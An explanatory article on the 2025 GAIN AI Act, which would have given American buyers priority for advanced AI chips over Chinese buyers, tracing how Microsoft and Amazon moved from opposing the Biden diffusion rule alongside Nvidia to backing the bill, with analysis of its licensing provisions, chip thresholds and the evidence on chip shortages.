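# Microsoft, Amazon and other US cloud companies on the GAIN AI Act's rule that American buyers come first

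## Early 2025: Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia on the same side

The GAIN AI Act was a 2025 proposal in the US Congress to let American buyers purchase advanced AI chips before buyers in China and certain other countries. To get permission to sell to those countries, a chipmaker would have had to certify that American customers had been given the chance to buy and that none were still waiting. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, opposed the proposal. Microsoft reportedly endorsed it in public and Amazon's cloud division in private, although both depend on Nvidia for chips. A few months earlier, all three companies had been lobbying against an earlier export rule. They shared some of their reasons for opposing that rule, but the reasons they did not share later divided them over the GAIN AI Act.

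### Chips, cloud companies and export licences

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the heavy parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. Many such chips descend from graphics processors, so the industry also calls them GPUs. They work in very large groups called clusters. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, told senators in May 2025 that a single cluster of 32,000 GPUs may need about 600 miles of fibre cable and 80,000 fibre connections (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 119-143*). It also said that the failure of one component can slow a whole training project or even make it fail, and that clusters typically deliver only 35 to 45 per cent of their theoretical computing capacity.

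Few businesses can build or run anything like this, so most rent computing time from cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which operate very large data centres. The largest cloud companies are called hyperscalers. A cloud company that cannot get enough chips has less computing time to rent out. Microsoft and Amazon are among Nvidia's biggest customers, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia Urge Trump to Revise Chip Export Curbs*, and Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in a single year, including land, power and cooling as well as chips.

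An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled product to a given country or customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules for AI chips, decides licence applications, and enforces the rules and its decisions. The controls also cover exports that aren't sales, such as Microsoft shipping Nvidia chips to its own data centre in Poland. A cloud company is therefore a customer of Nvidia at home and an exporter of Nvidia's products abroad, and export policy affects it in both roles.

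BIS can change the rules by regulation, and Congress can do so by law. Few stand-alone bills get through Congress, so members often try to attach their measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes every year. The GAIN AI Act's sponsors would later try that route, but in early 2025 the argument was about a regulation.

### The AI diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, with a week left of Joe Biden's presidency, BIS announced its "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", usually known as the AI diffusion rule. It started from a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips, as the law firm Kelley Drye explained in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, and then made exceptions. How much of an exception a country got depended on its tier. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial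 Intelligence Diffusion Export* gives the rough numbers:

| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 named allies, among them the United Kingdom, France, Japan and South Korea | Exempt from the restrictions |
| Second | About 120 countries | Caps on the quantity of chips |
| Third | Adversaries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | No access |

The caps came with security conditions for data centres abroad and the first US export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Exporters had until 15 May to comply.

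The Biden White House wanted to keep the most important computing on American soil and have the rest of the world build on American technology on American terms. It said it was essential "that we do not offshore this critical technology", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden’s new AI restrictions as ‘misguided’*. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the policy took account of both allies' wish to share in the benefits of AI and adversaries' capabilities.

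The cloud companies' problem was the second tier, which included Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Israel, India, Indonesia, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft had significant data centre operations in all of these countries, and in the Emirates it was developing AI data centres with G42, a local AI company. Services respond quickly only if data centres are reasonably close to their users, so Microsoft could not simply serve Warsaw or Abu Dhabi from Virginia. A cap also does damage before anyone reaches it, because a bank or ministry choosing a cloud supplier wants to know that it can buy more computing in three years' time, and under the rule no American supplier could promise that.

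Nvidia immediately attacked the rule in a statement with the word "misguided" in its title. Ned Finkle, its head of government affairs, wrote that the rule "threatens to derail innovation and economic growth worldwide", as reported in Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*. The cloud companies took longer to speak for themselves. Their trade association, whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, had warned in January that further restrictions could disrupt supply chains and put off partners, according to heise online's *New export restrictions*. Microsoft itself did not criticize the rule until the end of February, when Donald Trump was president and had not yet said what he would do with it.

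### 27 February 2025

Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, made the company's case in a blog post, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*. He argued that the caps worked against two of the new administration's aims, leadership in AI and a smaller trade deficit. Customers in second-tier countries, he wrote, had begun to worry that they would not get enough computing, and they would turn to China. Unless Washington changed the rule, he warned, it would become "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector". He compared the situation to 5G telecommunications, where Chinese equipment had spread quickly through other countries a decade earlier. Smith had just announced in Warsaw a $700 million expansion of Microsoft's data centres in Poland, and he pointed out that the project was buying electrical generators from a factory in Indiana.

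Smith asked the administration to abolish the second tier and its numerical caps, but to keep the rule's security standards for data centres, its bar on adversaries' use of advanced AI services, and its strict duties on operators to stop chips leaking to China. He also wanted the Commerce Department to have more resources for enforcement. Microsoft can meet such standards more easily than a small local operator can, which may have been part of their appeal. But Microsoft's support for them set it apart from Nvidia, whose January statement had described the whole rule as an attempt to rig the market.

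Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, made a similar complaint on Bloomberg Television a few hours later. He said the rule limited countries that were "natural allies of the US" and were going to need more chips. If American companies did not supply them, he said, "we're going to basically give up that business and those relationships". Bloomberg reported both men's remarks alongside a similar call from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and put the three companies' combined value at more than $8 trillion.

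All three companies argued that caps on friendly countries would make American firms lose business to others. This was a forecast, and Smith offered little evidence to test it. He named no customer that had switched to a Chinese supplier. A weaker form of the argument is easier to accept. Governments that want AI will buy what they can get, even if it is second best, and a buyer who has built on one country's equipment is hard to win back. This could hold even if Chinese chips are worse than Nvidia's, but only if China has enough of them to export, which Smith did not discuss in his post.

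### The Senate hearing of 8 May

Smith had a second chance to make the case when he appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee with the heads of OpenAI, CoreWeave and the chipmaker AMD. Axios' *AI leaders make their hands-off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) reported the same day that the administration was about to scrap the rule, and the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, spoke as if it would soon be gone. By then the main question was what should replace it.

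In his written testimony, *Winning the AI Race*, Smith (2025) told senators that Microsoft was building AI infrastructure in more than forty countries. He repeated the February position, which opposed caps but supported firm security standards. He also argued for moving quickly, because China was starting to offer developing countries subsidised access to scarce chips and promising to build them data centres, and he said whichever country's technology arrived first would be hard to displace.

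In person, Smith said that the winner of the AI race would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted. He noted that about 18 per cent of the world's people live in China and 4 per cent in the United States, leaving 78 per cent elsewhere. When Senator Andy Kim asked what Congress could do about it, Smith said that with the caps, the United States had told some 120 nations that they could not count on American supply, and that no country would stake its critical infrastructure on a supplier it was unsure of.

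Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, represents Washington, the home state of Microsoft and Amazon, and took a similar view. Her opening statement, published as the committee's *Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership in AI Technology and Exports*, called for distributing American chips very broadly, provided that foreign buyers keep them out of China's hands and let American cloud companies into their markets. The market-access condition doesn't concern Nvidia, which gets paid whether a chip goes into Microsoft's data center in Abu Dhabi or a local competitor's.

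In a written answer to Cantwell after the hearing, Smith was more specific about the caps. He wrote that Microsoft disagreed with sorting countries into tiers and with certain quantitative limits "absent a universal license". The U.S. Senate record does not explain the phrase, but it most naturally means a single permission for a company to ship chips to its data centres in many countries. If so, Microsoft could have accepted some limits on second-tier countries as long as it held such a licence. A similar provision, exempting approved American firms from some export licences, appeared in the GAIN AI Act's text that November.

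The Commerce Department officially announced the withdrawal on 13 May, two days before companies would have had to comply. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department said it would issue a regulation to formalize the rescission, and later a replacement rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime. The cloud companies were rid of the caps, but they did not get the tidier rule Smith had asked for, because the provisions he wanted to keep also went unenforced.

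### Friendly countries and China

None of this helped Nvidia's business in China. Export controls on China dated back to 2022, and the diffusion rule had left the country in the tier with no access. The day BIS dropped the rule, it also issued new guidance on the risks of using Huawei's AI chips, on letting American chips be used to train Chinese models, and on the tactics buyers use to divert chips to prohibited destinations.

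In early 2025 Nvidia objected to the older limits on China as well as the new caps on friendly countries. Just before the February statements, its finance chief, Colette Kress, had told analysts that data centre sales in China remained well below their level before the controls began. Huang said that revenue there had halved. He also said that the chips Nvidia could still sell in China were 60 times less powerful than its best, and that Huawei and others were gaining ground. He added that it was "hard to tell" whether export controls worked.

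Microsoft and Amazon objected only to the first. Cruz touched on this difference at the end of the May hearing, when he asked the four witnesses what should replace the diffusion rule. He said Nvidia wanted American chips everywhere, "even in China", while others wanted to hold back at least the most advanced ones. None of the witnesses argued for selling to China. Lisa Su, whose company AMD competes with Nvidia, said some restrictions were necessary. Smith said the most advanced chips should be free to leave the country if they were going to a data centre run by a trusted provider, with physical and digital security, protection against diversion, and controls to stop the Chinese military from using the chips remotely.

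That answer covers where Microsoft should be able to put chips but leaves open whether Nvidia should be able to sell its weaker chips to Chinese customers, which was legal at the time within limits. Smith's repeated support for keeping "advanced AI technology" from adversaries suggests a restrictive view, but he never said what counts as advanced. When asked about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had startled the industry that winter, he said that constraints encourage innovation in other ways. That remark slightly favors looser controls, since critics of export controls use the same observation to argue that the controls backfire, but Smith did not draw that conclusion. There is less evidence of Amazon's view, because Jassy's February remarks concerned allies and he did not mention sales to China.

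The cloud companies had no chips to sell in China and no reason that spring to quarrel with Nvidia, their main supplier, so this was not early opposition to Nvidia. Smith described China as a competitor for customers in other countries, whereas Nvidia saw China as a large market it had half lost.

Microsoft had not yet complained that chip sales abroad left American buyers short, which later became the central argument for the GAIN AI Act. In his written testimony, Smith said that perhaps the single biggest obstacle to building data centres in the United States was a lack of skilled workers, and that the country would need half a million new electricians over the next decade. He also complained about slow federal permits and an ageing electricity grid. When a senator asked him to say in five words what he needed from the government, his first two were "more electricians". CoreWeave came closer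 to the later argument by telling the committee that American cloud companies needed reliable access to components, but it asked for predictable policy and good relations with suppliers, not priority over foreign buyers.

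## September and October 2025: the priority rule and the argument from shortage

On 2 September 2025 Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act as an amendment to the defence bill. The amendment would put a condition on export licences, based on the complaint that chip sales abroad left American buyers short. Microsoft had not made that complaint in the spring. The text, in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), is about a page long.

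### From notice to licence

The amendment's licensing requirement was broader than its priority rule. BIS would have had to require a licence for advanced AI chips going to any country outside three lists of partner countries in the existing export rules. The duty to put Americans first applied only to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, including China, and to "countries of concern", which the director of national intelligence judged to be hosting, or intending to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country. *Jim Banks’ AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025) quotes Banks as saying that the bill "will not restrict chip exports to our allies". That was true of the priority rule, but sales to a friendly country missing from the three lists would still have needed a licence.

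Under the right of first refusal, a chipmaker that decided to sell to a buyer in one of the restricted countries had to post a notice where American buyers could see it, giving the terms of the sale, including price and quantity. US persons, a legal term that includes companies and universities, then had at least 15 business days to request some or all of the chips on the same terms. The chipmaker had to give anyone who asked preference over the foreign buyer. BIS was to run an online portal for the notices and write procedures for combining small requests until they matched the full quantity on offer.

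The chipmaker also had to certify three further things in its licence application:

- It had no current backlog of requests from US persons for the same chip or a comparable one.
- It could not foresee the export causing such a backlog, or reducing the production capacity available for American customers.
- It was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than Americans.

If the certification was missing, BIS had to deny the licence. If the certification was there, BIS could still say no.

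Suppose a chipmaker agrees to sell 10,000 chips to a company in China and posts the notice. American buyers ask for 6,000, and the chipmaker sells those to them. No American buyer wants the remaining 4,000 at that price, so the right of first refusal doesn't prevent the chipmaker from shipping them to China.

But suppose a university in Ohio ordered 200 better chips from the same chipmaker in the spring and is still waiting for them. It ignored the notice because it has no use for the model on offer. If the better chip counts as "comparable", the chipmaker has a backlog and cannot truthfully certify otherwise, so BIS must refuse the licence for all 4,000 chips. The small size of the university's order makes no difference, and the result would be the same if Americans had asked for none of the 10,000. On one reading, the 6,000 chips that Americans did ask for could also block the export of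 the rest, because they are unfilled American requests until the chipmaker delivers them, and the amendment did not define a backlog.

The backlog certification matters more than the right of first refusal for a company that always has some customer waiting. The policy statement at the top of the amendment called for restricting the less advanced chips while Americans were waiting for "those same chips", but the certification also covered comparable ones.

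### The H20 against the thresholds

The rule covered chips above certain levels of computing power or data speed. The main measure of computing power, total processing performance, is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Performance density is that figure divided by the chip's area.

The H20 is a useful test because Nvidia designed it for China to stay under earlier limits. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores* gives its speed as 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which multiplied by 8 gives 2,368. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* has the same total. The density figure comes from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). A chip came under the rule if it met any one row of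 the table.

| Test | Threshold | H20 | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing performance and density | 2,400 and 1.6 | 2,368 and 2.9 | No |
| Processing performance and density | 1,600 and 3.2 | 2,368 and 2.9 | No |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,400 GB per second | 4,000 | Yes |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1,100 GB per second | 900 | No |
| Both bandwidths together | 1,700 GB per second | 4,900 | Yes |

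The H20 is 32 points below the first computing threshold, but its memory is nearly three times as fast as the rule allowed. Memory speed matters a great deal for running a finished AI model, as opposed to training one.

### What the later bills changed

The sponsors and their allies tightened the wording in two stand-alone bills. John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced H.R. 5885, the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), on 31 October. Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced S. 3150, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), on 6 November. Both bills included the trusted US person exemption for approved American firms.

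| | September amendment | H.R. 5885 | S. 3150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice | Includes price and quantity | BIS decides the contents | No duty to publish prices, contract terms, delivery schedules or customers' names |
| Time to respond | 15 business days | 15 days | 15 business days |
| American buyer's duty | None stated | "Material steps" to complete the purchase within 15 business days | Same as H.R. 5885 |
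| Backlog | No definition | Documented requests that the seller has not filled, or cannot fill, within standard lead times | Same as H.R. 5885 |
| Foreseeable harm | No time limit | Harm within 12 months that the seller could reasonably foresee | Same as H.R. 5885 |
| Chips | The thresholds above | Adds chips already on the control list and any with a processing performance of 4,800; leaves out chips not meant for data centres | Same as H.R. 5885 |

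Both bills replaced the intelligence director's judgement with a fixed list of countries, plus Hong Kong and Macau. They also extended the rule to companies with headquarters or a parent company in those places, regardless of where the chips were being sent. H.R. 5885 put the backlog, foreseeable-harm and pricing tests inside its definition of the right of first refusal, which changed the text's structure more than its effect.

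Under these definitions, the 6,000 chips in the example would not count as a backlog as long as the chipmaker could deliver them on a normal schedule. If the university had a purchase order and its 200 chips were late by the industry's usual standards, they would count, and the 4,000 would still not ship. S. 3150 made this outcome more likely in one respect. Its backlog test treated chips as comparable if they had a substantially similar production process, infrastructure or supply, so a weak chip and a strong one from the same production line could be comparable.

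Both bills also made a company's statements to investors relevant to judging what it could foresee. A chief executive who had told shareholders that the company was sold out would have found it harder to tell BIS that it expected no shortage.

### Were American buyers short of chips?

In the amendment's opening statement, Banks and Warren argued for giving American buyers priority. They wrote, without giving figures, that demand for advanced AI chips "far exceeds the supply", that Americans had to wait many months for the latest ones, and that chips for embargoed countries and their close partners were taking up capacity that could otherwise serve Americans.

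Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an AI policy group, and the conservative think tank American Compass gave evidence of a chip shortage in a letter to Senate leaders on 9 September. They wrote that in late 2024 Nvidia's newest generation of chips, the Blackwell line, was sold out for about the next 12 months. They added that some analysts expected a bottleneck in advanced packaging, the manufacturing step that joins the processor to its memory, to last through 2028. Chips for China need the same packaging lines and high-bandwidth memory as chips for Americans, so on this argument every additional H20 made for China means fewer other chips.

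The letter also quoted Jensen Huang telling investors on 27 August: "Everything's sold out. H100s sold out. H200s are sold out." The H100 and H200 are Nvidia's previous generation of data centre chips. In the transcript, NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Huang says "the buzz is everything's sold out", then describes large cloud companies renting capacity from each other and start-ups scrambling to find any. He was repeating market talk, at least partly about rented computing time. The two groups left out "the buzz is", which makes the quotation sound more like an admission than it was.

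Nvidia had already answered this reading on 2 September, the day Banks and Warren filed the amendment. In a statement on X, which TheFly's *Nvidia says rumors of sold out chips categorically false* reproduces, it said that its cloud partners could rent out every H100 and H200 they had online, but that it could fill every new order for those chips without delay. Huang's remark and the statement can both be right, because cloud companies can have all their chips rented out while Nvidia still has plenty in stock, though Tom's Hardware thought otherwise in *Nvidia says its H100/H200 GPUs are not sold out* (2025).

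However, the statement covered less than it seemed to. On the August call, one analyst estimated that Blackwell had brought in about $27 billion that quarter, against $6 billion or $7 billion for the older chips. Nvidia said only that H20 sales did not affect Blackwell supply, not that buyers could get Blackwell without waiting. Nvidia's other replies were broader. It told reporters that "we never deprive American customers" to serve the rest of the world, as Malaya's *Nvidia says GAIN AI Act would restrict competition* (2025) reported, and that the amendment was trying to solve a problem that did not exist. It published no order book or delivery times that outsiders could use to check these claims.

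### Does the H20 take chips from Americans?

Few American buyers would choose an H20 to train a model. The H200 has more than six times its processing power, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The gap is much smaller for running models, and *Nvidia's New China AI Chips*, from SemiAnalysis, even put the H20 more than 20 per cent ahead of the H100 at that task. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said on the August call that the company had sold about $650 million of H20s to one customer outside China, though she did not say whether it was American.

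So direct competition for the chip was probably slight, and the supporters' case depends on the shared memory and packaging. That case is sound for H20s that Nvidia has yet to make, but weak for those it already has in stock. Kress said that Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if politics allowed. Since an analyst on the same call put the time from raw wafer to finished rack at 12 months, much of that supply must have existed already, at least in part-finished form. Selling it would have taken little memory or packaging from American customers. New production on the scale that Chinese companies wanted would have taken more. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, counted pending orders for more than 1.3 million chips, worth over $16 billion.

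The amendment's claim that sales to China were already depriving Americans of chips was harder to support. By 27 August Nvidia had shipped no H20s under its new licences, and China had fallen to a low single-digit percentage of the company's data centre revenue. It was reasonable to predict that large sales to China might leave Americans short of chips, but Banks and Warren presented this as already happening.

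### Chips or electricity

Nvidia's largest customers were best placed to know whether Americans were short of its chips, and two of them spoke to investors in late October. On 29 October, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that for the past few years the company had not been short of processors "per se", but that "we were short the space or the power" to put them in (Microsoft, 2025). The next day Andy Jassy told Amazon's investors that "maybe the bottleneck is power" across the industry, and that at some point it might move to chips. Later in the call he said, "We are not constrained in any way in buying NVIDIA" (Amazon, *AMZN Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025).

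Jassy's second remark is the best evidence on Nvidia's side, since it came from a customer with no obvious reason to help Nvidia. He was also promoting Amazon's own Trainium chips on the call, and chief executives seldom tell investors that they can't get supplies. Hood's remark is weaker evidence than it appears, because she was talking about the past. She also said that Microsoft was increasing its spending on processors and that demand was well ahead of capacity. "I thought we were going to catch up. We are not", she told analysts, and she expected the company to stay short of capacity until at least the end of its fiscal year, the following June.

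A data centre without electricity for more chips can't use an extra shipment from Nvidia, so it loses nothing that month if those chips go to China. But power shortages ease as new sites open, and companies order chips long before then. Jassy's guess that the bottleneck might move looks right in hindsight. A summary of Nvidia's August 2026 earnings call in StatementDog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿* describes strain across the whole supply chain and demand far above the supply that Nvidia had secured.

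Neither call offers much information about the small buyers whom Warren and the letter's signatories wanted to help. Amazon can buy all the Nvidia chips it wants while a start-up waits months for a few dozen. American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* argued that the start-up's problem is mostly money, and that large cloud companies buy most of the advanced chips while smaller firms cannot afford to own them and must rent. Priority over a Chinese buyer would not make a chip cheaper. It also would not move a start-up ahead of Amazon, because both later bills barred officials from choosing between American buyers who wanted the same chips.

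### The objections to the rule itself

Some critics thought the rule would do damage even if chips were scarce. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) objected that a right of first refusal brings third parties into a private negotiation. A Chinese buyer who knows that an American can take the deal at the last minute has less reason to negotiate, and public notice of the terms would help foreign chipmakers undercut American ones. This criticism was fair for the September text. It applies less well to S. 3150, which did not require sellers to publish prices or contract terms. That bill had been public for almost a month when Brookings published the paper on 3 December.

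The redrafting does less to answer Brookings' complaint about vagueness. Nvidia relies on other companies' factories, and a delay there can create a backlog that it did not expect. Officials might later decide that Nvidia should have foreseen the backlog. A cautious company might give up on sales to China rather than sign a certification that could later bring penalties.

That risk also weakens one of the supporters' arguments. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that if chips were plentiful, Nvidia could easily meet American demand and then export freely, so the rule would not hurt it. This argument largely holds for the right of first refusal. It is less convincing for the backlog certification, because even a well-supplied company has a few late orders, and one of them could be enough to block a sale.

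Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, made a different complaint in *GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*. He argued that the rule would cover older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, and so would protect American buyers rather than national security. The H20's memory speed shows that the rule did cover such chips. But Howell described them as not otherwise restricted for Chinese users, and the H20 already needed a licence. Under the rule, BIS would have had to refuse a licence even for a chip it considered safe to sell if an American customer was still waiting for a comparable one.

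Howell and Brookings both warned that American firms would lose the Chinese market to local rivals. Brad Smith had made a similar argument in February about Poland and the Emirates. The argument is less persuasive for China, because its government wants a domestic chip industry whatever Washington allows. Nvidia would still lose revenue that helps pay for its next designs.

### The Senate vote

The Senate had passed its defence bill, including the priority rule, by 77 votes to 20 on 9 October, before the earnings calls and the redrafting. Mondaq lists the right of first refusal and the backlog certification among the provisions that passed. According to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025), the rule went through in the manager's package, a bundle of amendments that the bill's managers treat as uncontroversial. The vote was on the whole bill,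 so it is a poor guide to how many senators supported the priority rule. Warren said the Senate had acted so that Americans would not have to "wait in line behind China's tech giants".

The House had passed its own defence bill in September with no comparable provision. Negotiators from the two chambers now had to agree on a single text, and both Nvidia and the White House wanted the rule left out.

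## November 2025: Microsoft and Amazon back the bill, and the industry divides

On 13 November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon had joined Microsoft in supporting the GAIN AI Act. In February both companies had opposed the diffusion rule alongside Nvidia, their main chip supplier. Now they disagreed with Nvidia, which wanted Congress to leave the priority rule out of the defence bill.

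Reuters' *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports*, a summary of the Wall Street Journal article, says that Microsoft had publicly backed the bill and that officials at Amazon's cloud unit had privately told Senate staff they supported it too. The Journal cited people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. A longer version of the summary, Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*, adds that Amazon declined to comment and that Microsoft did not immediately respond. Large companies often refuse to discuss private lobbying whether or not a story is right, so Amazon's failure to deny this one does little to confirm it.

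Although Microsoft's endorsement was described as public, Reuters quotes no statement from the company and does not say who spoke for it, when, or why. A month later, Chris Miller, who wrote the book *Chip War*, also counted both companies as supporters in *Trump wants to sell Nvidia chips to China* (Miller, 2025), but he linked to the Journal's article as evidence. The evidence that Microsoft endorsed the bill therefore comes largely from the Journal, and any account of the company's reasons is inference.

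### The trusted US person exemption

The bills that John Moolenaar and Jim Banks introduced on 31 October and 6 November gave cloud companies something that the September amendment had not. An American company that BIS approved as a "trusted United States person" could ship AI chips to its own data centres in most countries without some of the usual export licences. BIS would write the detailed standards after consulting the public, but both bills set minimum conditions:

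- The company has physical security, cybersecurity and other measures to stop anyone diverting the chips.
- It keeps at least half of its computing from these chips in the United States, measured by total processing performance.
- No entity based mainly in a country of concern owns more than 10 per cent of it.
- It passes an annual audit or provides an annual attestation that it meets the conditions.

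S. 3150, the Senate bill, also called for a preference for chips and components from factories that support the revival of American chipmaking.

The exemption applied only if the chips were not going to a country of concern and the trusted company still owned and controlled them once they were running. Microsoft could have used it to fill its own data centre in Abu Dhabi, but not to sell chips to G42, its Emirati partner. Neither bill limited how much computing could go to any one country. A company with 70 per cent of its computing in the United States and 30 per cent abroad could have more than doubled the amount abroad before it reached the limit.

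Neither bill set rules on who could rent the computing power. BIS could have required controls against remote use by the Chinese military, as Brad Smith had suggested in May, but the bills did not oblige it to.

The two bills also waived different licence requirements. The House bill, H.R. 5885, waived those in sections 742.6 and 744.23 of the export rules, while the Senate bill waived those in 742.4 and 744.23. Section 742.6 covers regional stability and contains the main licence requirement for AI chips. Section 742.4 covers national security, and 744.23 covers particular end uses, such as supercomputers. Read literally, the Senate bill would still have required the licence that Microsoft most needed for Abu Dhabi. This was probably a drafting mistake, since an exemption without the main chip licence would have been of little use to anyone, but Congress would have had to fix it.

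### From September to November

Moolenaar had changed his mind about exemptions, perhaps because someone persuaded him. On 2 September he filed his own version of the priority rule, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), as an amendment to the House's defence bill. Like the Senate amendment, it required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere outside the three lists of partner countries. It also stated that nothing in it could "limit, waive, or otherwise reduce" any existing licence requirement, but the bill he introduced two months later waived two of those requirements.

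The September text was mostly a burden for cloud companies. The Emirates were not on any of the three lists, so Microsoft would have needed a licence for every shipment there under a new law as well as under the existing rules. The text would also have let the intelligence director judge the Emirates a country of concern, whereas the November bills had a fixed list that did not include them.

The Senate had passed its defence bill on 9 October, between these two drafts, in a version that seems to have been close to September's. Cointelegraph's *US Senate passes GAIN Act prioritizing domestic AI and HPC chip sales* describes a licence requirement for all products containing an advanced chip, which matches the September text but not the narrower November bills. The article is an imperfect guide, because it also says Congress could refuse licences, a power found in neither the September filing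 nor the November bills. But Thomas Howell, in the CSIS paper, also thought the Senate's version revived key features of the diffusion rule, which Microsoft and Amazon had spent the spring attacking.

It is unclear whether Microsoft endorsed the bill before or after the exemption appeared. The Journal's report shows only that the endorsement came by 13 November, two weeks after Moolenaar introduced his bill. *Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025), a press release of 6 November, lists five senators as original cosponsors and no corporate supporters. Banks would have had good reason to mention Microsoft's public backing if he had it, so the omission slightly suggests that the endorsement came after the release, but the release is very short.

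### Microsoft's chips in Abu Dhabi

On 3 November Microsoft announced that it would send some of Nvidia's most advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates, although Donald Trump had said that such chips would not leave the United States (Associated Press, *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE*, 2025). Microsoft needed export licences for the chips, which the Commerce Department had approved in September. Microsoft gave the quantity as the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip used here as a unit of computing power. The actual number of chips was much smaller, because the new GB300s are far more powerful. Microsoft already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the country under licences from the Biden administration, so the new licences covered nearly three times that amount of computing power.

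A week later, Smith told Semafor that Microsoft had been on the verge of running out of computing capacity in the Emirates (*Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*, 2025). "Thank goodness our license applications were approved when they were", he said. Trump had visited the Gulf in May, and his officials had set out a plan to ship hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, but the licences were slow to follow. Smith expected other large cloud companies to get licences and expand in the Emirates too.

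This shows that Microsoft could lose customers if a licence was slow to arrive, and that it was planning more shipments of the kind the exemption would have made easier, though none of it mentions the GAIN AI Act. The company intended to spend more than $5.5 billion on data centres in the Emirates between 2026 and 2029.

Smith's earlier requests also resemble the exemption. In July, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025), he wanted the government to use the Emirates deal as a template for others, with trusted data centres and strong security in exchange for permission to export. He warned that burdensome controls could stop the United States from leading the world in AI service exports. But Smith also wanted foreign partners such as G42 to qualify, and the exemption was only for American companies. Microsoft had invested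 $1.5 billion in G42, and Smith sat on its board. In November, G42 was still waiting for its own licences.

### Why support a rule against Nvidia?

Under the November bills, the priority rule would have put cloud companies ahead of Chinese buyers in the queue for chips, and the exemption would have made it easier for them to move chips to their own foreign data centres.

Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* emphasized the benefit to cloud companies, reporting that supporters expected them to get preferential access to scarce chips. Judging by their October earnings calls, this benefit was small for Microsoft and Amazon at the time, and Nvidia was selling too little in China for them to gain much from being served before Chinese buyers. The priority rule would have been worth more as insurance in case Washington let Nvidia sell its better chips to China, since Chinese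 companies would then be bidding for the same products that Microsoft and Amazon buy.

The exemption was more clearly valuable, at least to Microsoft. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia’s China chip exports* (2025) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and the AI company Anthropic all favoured the exemption because it would ease their operations abroad. The article quotes none of them, and it calls Chuck Schumer the Senate majority leader when he led the minority. The reported motive is odd for Anthropic, which mostly rented its computing from cloud companies and so had few chips of its own to move. It is plausible for Microsoft, because Smith had been asking for something similar since the spring.

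Miller suggested another motive. He argued that limits on chip sales hurt chip designers but help American cloud companies, because Chinese rivals such as Alibaba and Huawei could compete with Microsoft and Amazon for customers around the world if they could buy the best American chips. Miller cites no statement from Microsoft or Amazon about their reasons, and his article is unreliable on the bill's contents. It describes a 30-day notice period and a power for Congress to block sales, neither of which is in the September or November texts.

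The bills support his argument, though. They covered Chinese companies' purchases anywhere in the world, so Alibaba could not have avoided the rule by putting its chips in Singapore, where it might compete with Amazon for customers. Since February, Smith had also been describing China as a competitor for customers in other countries.

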